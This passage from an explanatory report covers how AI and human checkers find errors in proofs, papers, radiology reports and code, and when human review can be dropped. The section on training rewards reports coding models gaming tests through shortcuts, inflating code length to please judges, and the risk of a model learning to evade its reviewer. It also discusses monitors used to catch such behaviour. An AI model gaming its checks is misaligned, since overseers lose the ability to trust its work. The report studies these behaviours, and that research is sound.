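| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" and had to change or add seven or eight pages. Nearly all the STOC authors would use PAT again, although only 55.8% found its feedback mostly factual. They seem to have thought that finding a serious error was worth the time spent dismissing false claims. One of the most frequent complaints was that PAT wrongly called a proof incorrect. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, and nobody independently checked the errors they reported.

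### AI reviews beside human reviews

#### The AAAI-26 pilot

The artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 gave every paper in its main track an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Authors and committee members could then rate AI and human reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

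The AI reviews' largest advantage, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed the AI review had raised something a human would struggle to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their assessment of the paper.

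These results are opinions from a voluntary survey. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so an author whose paper was rejected had more reason to resent the human reviews.

#### Scientists rate the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 specialist scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original human reviewers and the rest from three AI agents. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, which shows how much expert time it takes to settle findings when nobody can run the work under review.

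On a combined measure of all three qualities, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated humans. The study comes closer than most to showing that a model can beat expert reviewers, because the human reviewers were specialists chosen by the journals and the model was compared with the best of up to three on each paper.

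The rules probably helped the AI reviewers, though. The researchers told each agent to make at most five criticisms and to support them with quotations. The human reviewers averaged 8.8 criticisms and wrote for an editor who had not asked for supporting quotations. A person who had to choose their best five and document each one might have scored higher. The combined measure also doesn't show how many of a paper's flaws a reviewer found. On correctness alone, the AI reviewers did worse than the top-rated human. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from being unfamiliar with a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues.

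About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised were missing from the human reviews, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. Adding several would bring less variety than adding several human reviewers, since pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of issues and pairs of human reviewers on only 3%.

#### Whether a paper is worth publishing

An editor still has to decide whether to publish, because a paper without errors may contain nothing new, and one with a wrong equation in an appendix may still deserve publication after a correction. None of the three systems was designed to make that decision: Bianchi and colleagues excluded novelty and importance, PAT does not rank papers, and the AAAI reviews included no recommendation.

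It would also be hard to test how well a model judges which papers to accept. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would therefore seem wrong about many papers if it were graded against the other's.

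### Errors in radiology reports

A language model that reads only the text of a radiologist's report cannot compare it with the scan. It can catch a report that describes a fracture of the left wrist and then concludes that the right wrist is broken, but somebody has to look at the scan to find out which statement is wrong. If the radiologist wrote "left" throughout and the fracture is on the right, the model cannot detect the error from the text.

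The most recent work uses doctors' real mistakes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 reports from one hospital and the records of how staff had modified them. These mistakes are more realistic than planted ones but, like bugs from a project's history, they include only those that somebody noticed.

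Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two models "zero-shot", or without examples of the task, and gave the result in their title, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. Neither model was among the strongest by the time the study appeared, so newer ones might do better. The result still matters to hospitals that run older models on their own computers to keep patients' data private.

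The specialised checker *RadCLARE*, a small language model trained on about 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports, has done well on a broader set of errors. Experts marked 506 errors in 1,000 other reports, and RadCLARE found 437 of them, a recall of 86.4%. Its precision was 88.3%, which implies about 495 findings, including 58 false alarms. The experts agreed substantially but not perfectly on what counted as an error (0.77 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so some of RadCLARE's apparent mistakes may be debatable.

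Most errors in a report do no harm. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites estimates that 3% to 5% of errors create a tangible risk of a delayed diagnosis or injury. If that holds for the 506 errors, about 15 to 25 would be dangerous. RadCLARE would catch between 13 and 22 of them at its average recall, among 495 findings. Its recall on so small a group could be very different from its average, so a hospital would need to see recall on the dangerous errors separately.

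The same article reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced ones miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors. Experts created the answer key for RadCLARE's test, so the test does not show whether a radiologist reading at normal speed would have found more or fewer than 437 errors.

Direct comparisons with doctors date back to at least 2024. Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in radiology reports and had GPT-4 and six radiologists look for them. GPT-4 found about 83%, close to the radiologists' average, but the best radiologist found about 95%. In the same year, MEDEC, a test on clinical notes with planted errors, found that doctors still did better than the language models of the time.

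### The three fields on the same measures

The recall figures below are for different kinds of error and use different scoring rules, so comparing them does not show which field is easiest for machines. The comparisons with experts come from the tests described above.

| | Mathematical proofs | Research papers | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every step follows from earlier ones | Correct calculations and claims, and conventions that are often unwritten | Agreement with the scan, which a text-only checker cannot see |
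| Can people settle a finding cheaply? | Yes, if there is a counterexample; otherwise an expert must read the proof | Often for a wrong number or equation, seldom for a flaw in method | Yes for a contradiction, but correcting it may require the scan |
| Recall | 89.7% of 29 known errors (Jayaram and colleagues) | 60% of 90 planted errors (Bianchi and colleagues); 71% of 100 (Litvak) | 86.4% of 506 errors (*RadCLARE*) |
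| Precision | Not measured in that test | 83.2% (Bianchi and colleagues); not measured by Litvak | 88.3% (*RadCLARE*) |
| Comparison with experts | None; experts' marks were the answer key | None for recall; GPT-5.2's criticisms rated above those of the best human reviewer (Kim and colleagues) | None for RadCLARE; GPT-4 near the average of six radiologists in 2024, but below the best |

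## Errors that the writer and the checker share

Many teams now have one AI model write code and the same model, or a different one, review it. The review can only catch mistakes the reviewer recognises. If the model that wrote the label program's length test overlooked the extra zero byte, a reviewer that also tends to overlook it would approve the test, however many times it read the code.

### What makes two checks independent

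Two checks are independent if a miss by one gives no information about whether the other will miss the same defect. In that case,

share that both miss = *a* × *b*,

where *a* and *b* are the shares that each checker misses alone. If each misses 30% of the defects, independent checkers both miss 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 30% and the second check adds nothing. In a program with 1,000 defects, that is the difference between 90 remaining defects and 300.

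Checkers with nothing else in common can still miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose each checker misses 10% of the easy half of the defects and 50% of the hard half, which is still 30% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both checkers miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall instead of 9%. For two equally good checkers that each have a chance *q* of missing a particular defect,

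share that both miss = (average *q*)² + variance of *q*.

In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.04. The more the defects differ in difficulty, the more of them both checkers miss.

Misleading information can have the same effect. In the Selenium task described earlier, a misleading comment and description led every model to approve a faulty condition. Adding another company's model would help only if that model tested the condition instead of relying on the description.

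### Shared misses in CRBugBench

In CRBugBench, human reviewers missed 50% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If their misses were independent, about 14% of the bugs would have been missed by both. The actual share was 17.9%, though the human figure is 50% only because the test was designed so that human reviewers had missed half the bugs.

Comparing the two halves avoids this problem. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those that reviewers had missed. If its misses were independent of the reviewers' misses, these two rates would be about equal, whatever the mix of bugs in the test. The gap suggests that reviewers and Opus 5 find some of the same bugs hard. Part of it may also come from errors in how Yang and colleagues traced the missed bugs to the changes that introduced them.

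### Estimating what both checkers missed

The formula that Category Labs borrowed from ecologists can also estimate how many defects two checkers both missed, based on the overlap between the defects they found. If checker A finds 30 defects, checker B finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the checkers found 50, so about 10 remain.

Shared blind spots can make this estimate far too low. Suppose the program has another 30 defects that neither checker can recognise. The counts of 30, 40 and 20 stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 90, and 40 defects remain undetected rather than 10. The estimate can also be too high. If A looks mainly for memory errors and B for permission flaws, their lists will hardly overlap, even if few defects remain undetected.

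*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which the true number of errors was known. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. In a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. The formula gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors in total, which would leave 17 still to find. In fact, 65 remained, nearly four times as many. These counts are approximate because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand.

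### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, because they show which wrong answer each model chose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the paper compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong.

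| Leaderboard | Models | Pairs choosing the same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

These percentages show that when two models both fail, they often fail in the same way. They do not show how often the models fail on the same questions, which matters more for two checkers looking for defects. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that does:

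similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The original similarity measure counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives each option.

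In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key might explain some of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not have continued.

Another possible cause is training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models that had seen a particular bug in training were more likely to reproduce it and to prefer it to the corrected code. Having seen the correction helped only a little. Developers often train their models on the same public code, so different models may have picked up the same bugs.

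#### Why a majority vote can fail

Taking the most common answer from several models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, since every model's vote counted equally.

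At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which minority answer to trust. But a reproducer can often show whether a claimed bug in code is real. Testing every model's findings therefore makes more sense than voting, which could discard a real bug because only one model noticed it.

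### Do models favour work like their own?

A model that judges responses without an answer key may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves.

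Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge from another company may therefore still favor a model if the two make similar mistakes.

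A model can also prefer its own work because the work is better. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to short Python problems without being told who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's solution in 63.4% of the same pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 64.2%. Only the gap of 11 to 12 percentage points between Claude's rate and theirs suggests self-preference.

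This was the only clear case in the comparisons of unaltered code, and the study attributes the self-preference it found to surface style that people can remove. Choosing the better of two solutions is also a different task from finding a defect, so the result doesn't show that Claude Haiku misses more bugs in its own code.

### Does a different model find more?

Models can find many of their own mistakes when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that an automated prover had shown to be vulnerable, and they recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same way. They wrongly approved 83 of the 262 updates (32%) that had changed the code's behaviour. Five models approved almost none of their own mistakes, while another five approved between 20% and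 100%. These figures don't show whether a different model would have caught more.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared the two arrangements directly on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and returned a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
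|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 did. But Claude was also much better at these problems, and it solved slightly more of them alone than the two models solved together when GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the two models solved 3 problems that Claude had failed alone but failed 13 that Claude had solved alone. The experiment supports using a strong reviewer, but it does not show whether using a different model also helped.

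Song's experiment has the same difficulty. Two reviews by Claude, which had written the work, found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with 82 on the 29 pieces of work with complete results. That gap could be due to chance.

Claude did not seem to be at a disadvantage when it reviewed its own code, where it had the highest F1 score of any model (F1 combines precision and recall). On the tutorials, it had the lowest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Claude had planted the errors itself, which may have affected how easily it found them. The other models raised some false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. At least 136 of their 1,995 appeared to claim that a tool or feature Claude had used did not exist.

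Mixing models has done little for reviews of single code changes. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three separate reviews of each change into one list. Average recall rose from 57.3% to 60.8% when all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 59.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote one. The score counted only the top five findings, so the combined list may have ranked some correct findings too low to count.

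*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code samples and found that they mostly detected the same bugs. In 19 samples, no model found anything. Adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the F1 score, because it brought in more false alarms and few new bugs.

These results seem to conflict with Zou's test on 14 whole projects, where different models found mostly different flaws. A large project may contain so many flaws that each search finds only a small share, leaving many for another model to find. A single change may contain only one or two bugs, and if they are easy, most models will find them. A second model is therefore more likely to be worth paying for in a large search than in a routine review.

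### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Developers also use checkers to train the models that write code. In reinforcement learning, the writer attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The writer learns to produce what the checker passes, including any faulty work that the checker cannot recognise.

Suppose a model's code contains 100 defects and the checker catches 90. Training the model then reduces the number of defects that the checker can catch from 90 to 9, but leaves the 10 that it misses. The new code has only 19 defects, of which the checker catches 9, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 47% although the checker has not changed. Recall measured before training no longer describes how well the checker works on the new code.

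Hard tasks make the problem worse. If 1% of attempts are correct and 4% are wrong but pass the checker, four out of five rewarded attempts are wrong. Training on those rewards could reinforce the wrong answers more than the right ones.

#### Keeping the checker up to date

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed checker can remain a good reward as the writer improves. The team describes any test or judge as only an approximation of what people want, and expects training to widen the gap between the two. It proposes to keep improving the checker alongside the writer.

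In one experiment, the team trained a coding model with tests as the reward. Some attempts passed the tests by taking shortcuts instead of solving the problem as intended. The team then added a monitor that examined the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts. The averages over three coding benchmarks were:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
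| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, but more than 40% of its passes involved a shortcut.

The team used the same monitor to help train the model and to label shortcuts in these results. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor could not detect, the table would list it as a legitimate pass. The team reduced this risk by having an agent regularly inspect new attempts and add any shortcuts it found to the monitor's list. A monitor not used in training would give stronger evidence.

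The Qwen Team saw a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that scored screenshots and source code gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote longer and longer code. The team replaced these judges with one that clicked through the page in a browser and scored what happened. Code length then stayed stable, and the models did better on test tasks.

#### Stronger and different checkers

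A more accurate checker also provides a better reward for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared weak and strong checkers that scored answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. Before training, the strong checker agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, and the weak one 76% to 82%.

Even with the strong checker, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that medical answers newly earned credit for during training, and 19% to 28% for science answers. These shares did not rise as training continued, which is some evidence against the Qwen Team's view that the gap must widen, although a longer run or a more capable writer might give a different result.

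Training may also work better when the two models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues had small models label data and used the labels to train larger models, testing 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than the small models' 79.2%. The gains tended to be larger when the two models' mistakes were less alike, though this relationship was much weaker after the researchers controlled for the models' difference in accuracy. The small models labeled data rather than judging finished work, so the benefit may not carry over to checkers whose verdicts are used as rewards.

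## Which checks can be handed to a machine

Dropping the human reader saves a lot of time, but a team may know its checker's recall and precision and still not know whether doing so is wise. That depends on more than the number of defects the machine finds.

### The argument for dropping the human check

The argument for replacing human reviewers with a machine needs five premises:

- The machine finds more of the relevant defects than the reviewers do.
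- Its check covers everything the human review was for.
- The defects it misses do a tolerable amount of harm.
- People can settle its findings cheaply.
- Its errors are sufficiently independent of the writer's.

Evidence that a machine finds more defects than people do usually comes from other teams' code. The best agent beat the human score in CRBugBench, but agents did worse on private code than on public code. Yang and colleagues advise teams to build a similar test from the bugs in their own project's history and to repeat it periodically. Some newer models in their study scored higher overall but missed bugs that an older model had caught. Even if the machine does well on such a test, it has been compared only with people working alone. A team that drops the human check loses the defects that people would have caught and the machine did not.

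Whether a machine can fully replace human review depends on why people were reviewing. Colleagues read pull requests partly to judge whether a change is worth making and to learn how the code works. By contrast, people triage a static analyser's warnings mainly to separate real defects from false alarms. GitHub has experimented with giving that job to a model. It describes the work as repetitive, because many false alarms follow patterns that people spot easily but find hard to write down as rules.

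The harm from a missed defect depends on the software and on whether anyone can undo the damage. A misaligned logo on an internal page hardly matters, but a door code can't be made secret again once strangers have read it.

A finding is easy to check when it comes with a reproducer, but many review comments don't have one. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. On her own code, she sometimes thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right, so a reviewer in a hurry would have dismissed a correct comment.

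Independence is the hardest premise to confirm. A team that lets a model write its code needs to test the checker on that code, not only on human mistakes.

Few of the checks discussed so far clearly satisfy all five premises:

| Check | Can a machine do it without a human check? |
|---|---|
| Does each step of a Lean proof follow? | Yes, for the statement as written in Lean |
| Do the totals and cross-references in a draft agree? | Often, because a miss usually does little harm and anyone can confirm a finding |
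| Can a code change cause a memory error? | Only where a missed error would do little harm |
| Is a static analyser's warning real? | Not yet at Tencent, where the models discarded too many real bugs |
| How severe is a vulnerability? | No, because the answer depends on how people use the software |
| Should the team accept a pull request? | Seldom, because the review usually has other purposes besides finding defects |

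Lean is a conventional program that applies fixed rules, so it does not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. Whether the memory check can be handed to a machine depends on the program being checked. A company might hand it over for a tool that three employees use, but keep a person involved for a program that reads data from the internet.

### Four ways to divide the work

A company does not have to choose between a person and a machine. It could use any of these arrangements:

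- With the machine as an extra reader, people review every change as before and the machine adds its findings.
- With the machine first, a person judges its findings and decides whether to merge the change.
- With selected human review, the machine reviews every change and people review only those that a rule picks out, such as changes that affect payments.
- With no human review, the machine's verdict decides whether the change goes in.

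Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 defects and recall is the same as in CRBugBench, rounded to 50% for people, 72% for the machine and 82% for both together. People alone would miss 25 defects, the machine alone 14, and the two together 9.

The cheapest arrangement depends on how much reviews and missed defects cost. In this example, a full human review costs $40, a machine review $3, judging the machine's findings on a change $10, and each missed defect $1,000. When the machine reviews first, the person accepts all its correct findings but adds none of her own. For selected human review, the rule picks 200 changes containing 30 of the defects, and recall is the same on those changes as on the rest.

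The last column changes one assumption. One of the 50 defects now prints door codes on labels and costs the company $500,000 if it gets through. Human reviewers catch it, but the machine does not.

| Arrangement | Defects missed | Total cost if all defects are ordinary | Total cost if one is the door codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Machine as an extra reader | 9 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
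| Machine first, person deciding | 14 | $27,000 | $526,000 |
| Selected human review | 11 | $22,000 | $22,000 or $521,000 |
| No human review | 14 | $17,000 | $516,000 |

If all the defects are ordinary, using the machine alone costs the least and using people alone costs the most. Having people also read everything the machine checks catches five more defects for $40,000, or $8,000 each, but missing each one would have cost only $1,000.

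The door codes reverse that ranking. People working alone now cost the company about an eighth as much as the machine alone, although they miss 11 more defects. Selected human review is the cheapest option if the rule picks the change with the door codes and among the most expensive if it does not.

The company will not know in advance whether such a defect is coming. Adding a full human review to the machine's costs $35,000 more than having no human review, after allowing for the ordinary defects it catches. The extra cost is therefore worthwhile if

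chance of a very costly defect that only people would catch × its cost > $35,000.

At $500,000, the chance has to be above 7%, or about one in every 14 batches of 1,000 changes. Few companies could estimate so small a chance from their own records.

The serious defect could also be one that people miss and the machine catches, such as a buffer overrun that lets an attacker take control. Relying on people alone would then be the damaging mistake. In either case, average recall is not enough to choose between people and the machine.

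### When people read the machine's review first

The figure of nine missed defects depends on people searching just as carefully when they can see the machine's findings. An experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives reason to doubt that they do.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, they started from nothing. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had prepared themselves but told the developers a machine had produced.

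| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working without help found half. If developers who were given these reviews had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they did no better than the unaided group. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned.

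The additional issues they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the other issues ChatGPT raised an average of 1.6. Even complete AI reviews did not save time, because the developers using them still had to check each comment against the code.

A 2026 model would probably have found more of the planted issues, and the complete review shows that developers will report good findings they are given. But a better model would not necessarily make people search the rest of the code. If they stop searching, the extra-reader arrangement misses 14 defects instead of 9, and the company pays for 1,000 human reviews that add nothing to recall. Similarly, the contractors who worked with CriticGPT mainly removed invented problems and caught few extra bugs. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review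 only after they have submitted their own comments.

Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, with two versions of an AI review tool. One gave a full review at the start, and the other answered the developer's questions. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

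If a person approves a machine's early mistake, every later step can go wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong problem report. If the programmer approves the link without checking it, other agents may summarise the change incorrectly and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. The same article cites a study in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52% of them, so a quick approval is weak evidence that a suggestion was right.

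Scientific journals and conferences also face the question of which checks to hand to a machine. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that referees who see AI suggestions may defer to them and become more alike in their opinions. It calls for experiments on whether referees catch the AI's errors or repeat them.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses its own code reviewer on every internal pull request. In a blog post, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain how the company designed it and what happened when engineers used it.

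Earlier code review systems usually gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code, as OpenAI's code reviewer does, human evaluators found that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers tend to bypass a tool that wastes their time. It describes the value of a comment with a formula:

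value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the further cost of a false alarm. The value is positive when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*).

If checking a comment costs $20, a false alarm costs another $30 and a missed defect would cost $200, the reviewer should comment when it estimates at least a 22% chance that the defect is real. It should never mention a typo that would cost $5, because checking the comment costs more than the typo. For a $500,000 defect, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough. The reviewer should therefore aim for high precision in ordinary comments but accept many more false alarms where a miss could be ruinous. Teams can adjust this balance by changing the reviewer's instructions.

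Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Like the share of comments that programmers at Beko resolved, this figure measures neither precision nor recall. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, though people who leave reactions may not be typical.

OpenAI uses the same model to write code for its engineers and to review it. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests it had written entirely, compared with 53% on those written by people. In OpenAI's tests on known issues, the reviewer also found a larger share of them in human-written code. Both gaps could arise because the model overlooks the same problems when writing and reviewing, or because people and models produce different kinds of defect. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code and continues to watch for a model that learns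 to avoid its own checks.

The post calls over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. In her talk, Trębacz said people had already started to rely on the reviewer this way. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes need bug fixes later, but it gives no number and no comparison group.

All these figures are OpenAI's own, from 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an update. In an account of how Datadog, a software-monitoring company, uses the tool, OpenAI quotes an engineering manager who values it for finding critical flaws that people struggle to see, not for copying Datadog's best reviewers.

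### Where security teams keep people

When security teams scan code for vulnerabilities, a machine often searches first and people then decide which findings matter. Agents used by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found more than 100 serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.

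Mandiant's consultants check the agents' work at the start and end of the search. The agents first draft a threat model, which describes what the program does and where an attacker could reach it, and a consultant must approve it before the search continues. The consultant also sets a filter to screen out weak hypotheses, as Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) explains. Other agents then confirm or reject the rest. Consultants try to exploit every confirmed flaw and discard any they cannot exploit.

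This procedure improves precision more than recall, because the consultants test only what the agents confirmed. Mandiant estimates what the agents miss by running them on programs containing flaws that its consultants planted and proved exploitable.

GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, has published figures that show how much its human check removes. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a search of more than 40 projects in which the model first suggested likely problems and then examined each one with fresh context:

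| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model suggested | 1,003 |
| Suggestions that the model then judged to be vulnerabilities | 139 |
| After merging duplicates | 91 |
| Flaws that people confirmed and thought worth reporting | 19 |

People removed 72 of the 91 findings, 20 because they could not reproduce them and 52 because they considered them too minor to report. If the model had sent all 91 directly to maintainers, nearly four out of five would have been a poor use of their time. Each of the 20 false findings had sound evidence in the code, but in many cases something outside the code, such as a protection built into web browsers, made the attack fail.

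GitHub then wrote instructions to help the model filter out minor flaws. The filter removed about half of them, but it also labelled a couple of borderline flaws as minor when the team had already reported them. The model had rejected 864 of its original suggestions, and the published figures do not show how many of those were real flaws.

In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub's Peter Stöckli says a researcher checks every report before it goes out, so the work of sorting out false alarms falls on GitHub instead of the maintainers. The researcher also answers the maintainers' questions and helps test the fix. Stöckli believes this contributes to the team's 95% fix rate.

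Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits, uses a similar arrangement for open-source projects. Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI says this step matters because its models find many vulnerabilities but also produce many false positives. Maintainers still decide which patches to accept.

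According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, engineers submitted 64 pull requests to 19 projects in the first week, and maintainers had merged 37 by the time of the report. The company now considers finding bugs the easy part. Removing duplicates was also fairly easy to automate, but without guidance the models rated everything as critical. False alarms fell sharply when the models had access to a project's own security documentation. This suggests maintainers can hand over more of the triage if they first write down what they would otherwise have to explain.

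Trail of Bits sells expert review, so it has a reason to emphasise the value of experts. OpenAI and Google sell AI models and would benefit from showing that people are unnecessary, so their decision to keep human reviewers is more persuasive. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, Anthropic similarly recommends verifying repairs by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers at current model capabilities.

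### The case for unattended review

Supporters of unattended review can argue that people can no longer read every code change carefully. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman gave that figure at a conference. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized company whose managers told staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have gone further and built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement.

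If the reviewers in the earlier example had time for only half of the 1,000 changes, chosen at random, people alone would miss about 37 of the 50 defects, while the machine alone would miss 14. The experiment with NASA's programmers showed that human review is weak even without time pressure. A hurried reviewer who approves whatever the machine passes may add only delay and the false impression that two independent checks took place. Dropping the human check could then even make the company safer, because nobody would rely on a review that was only a formality.

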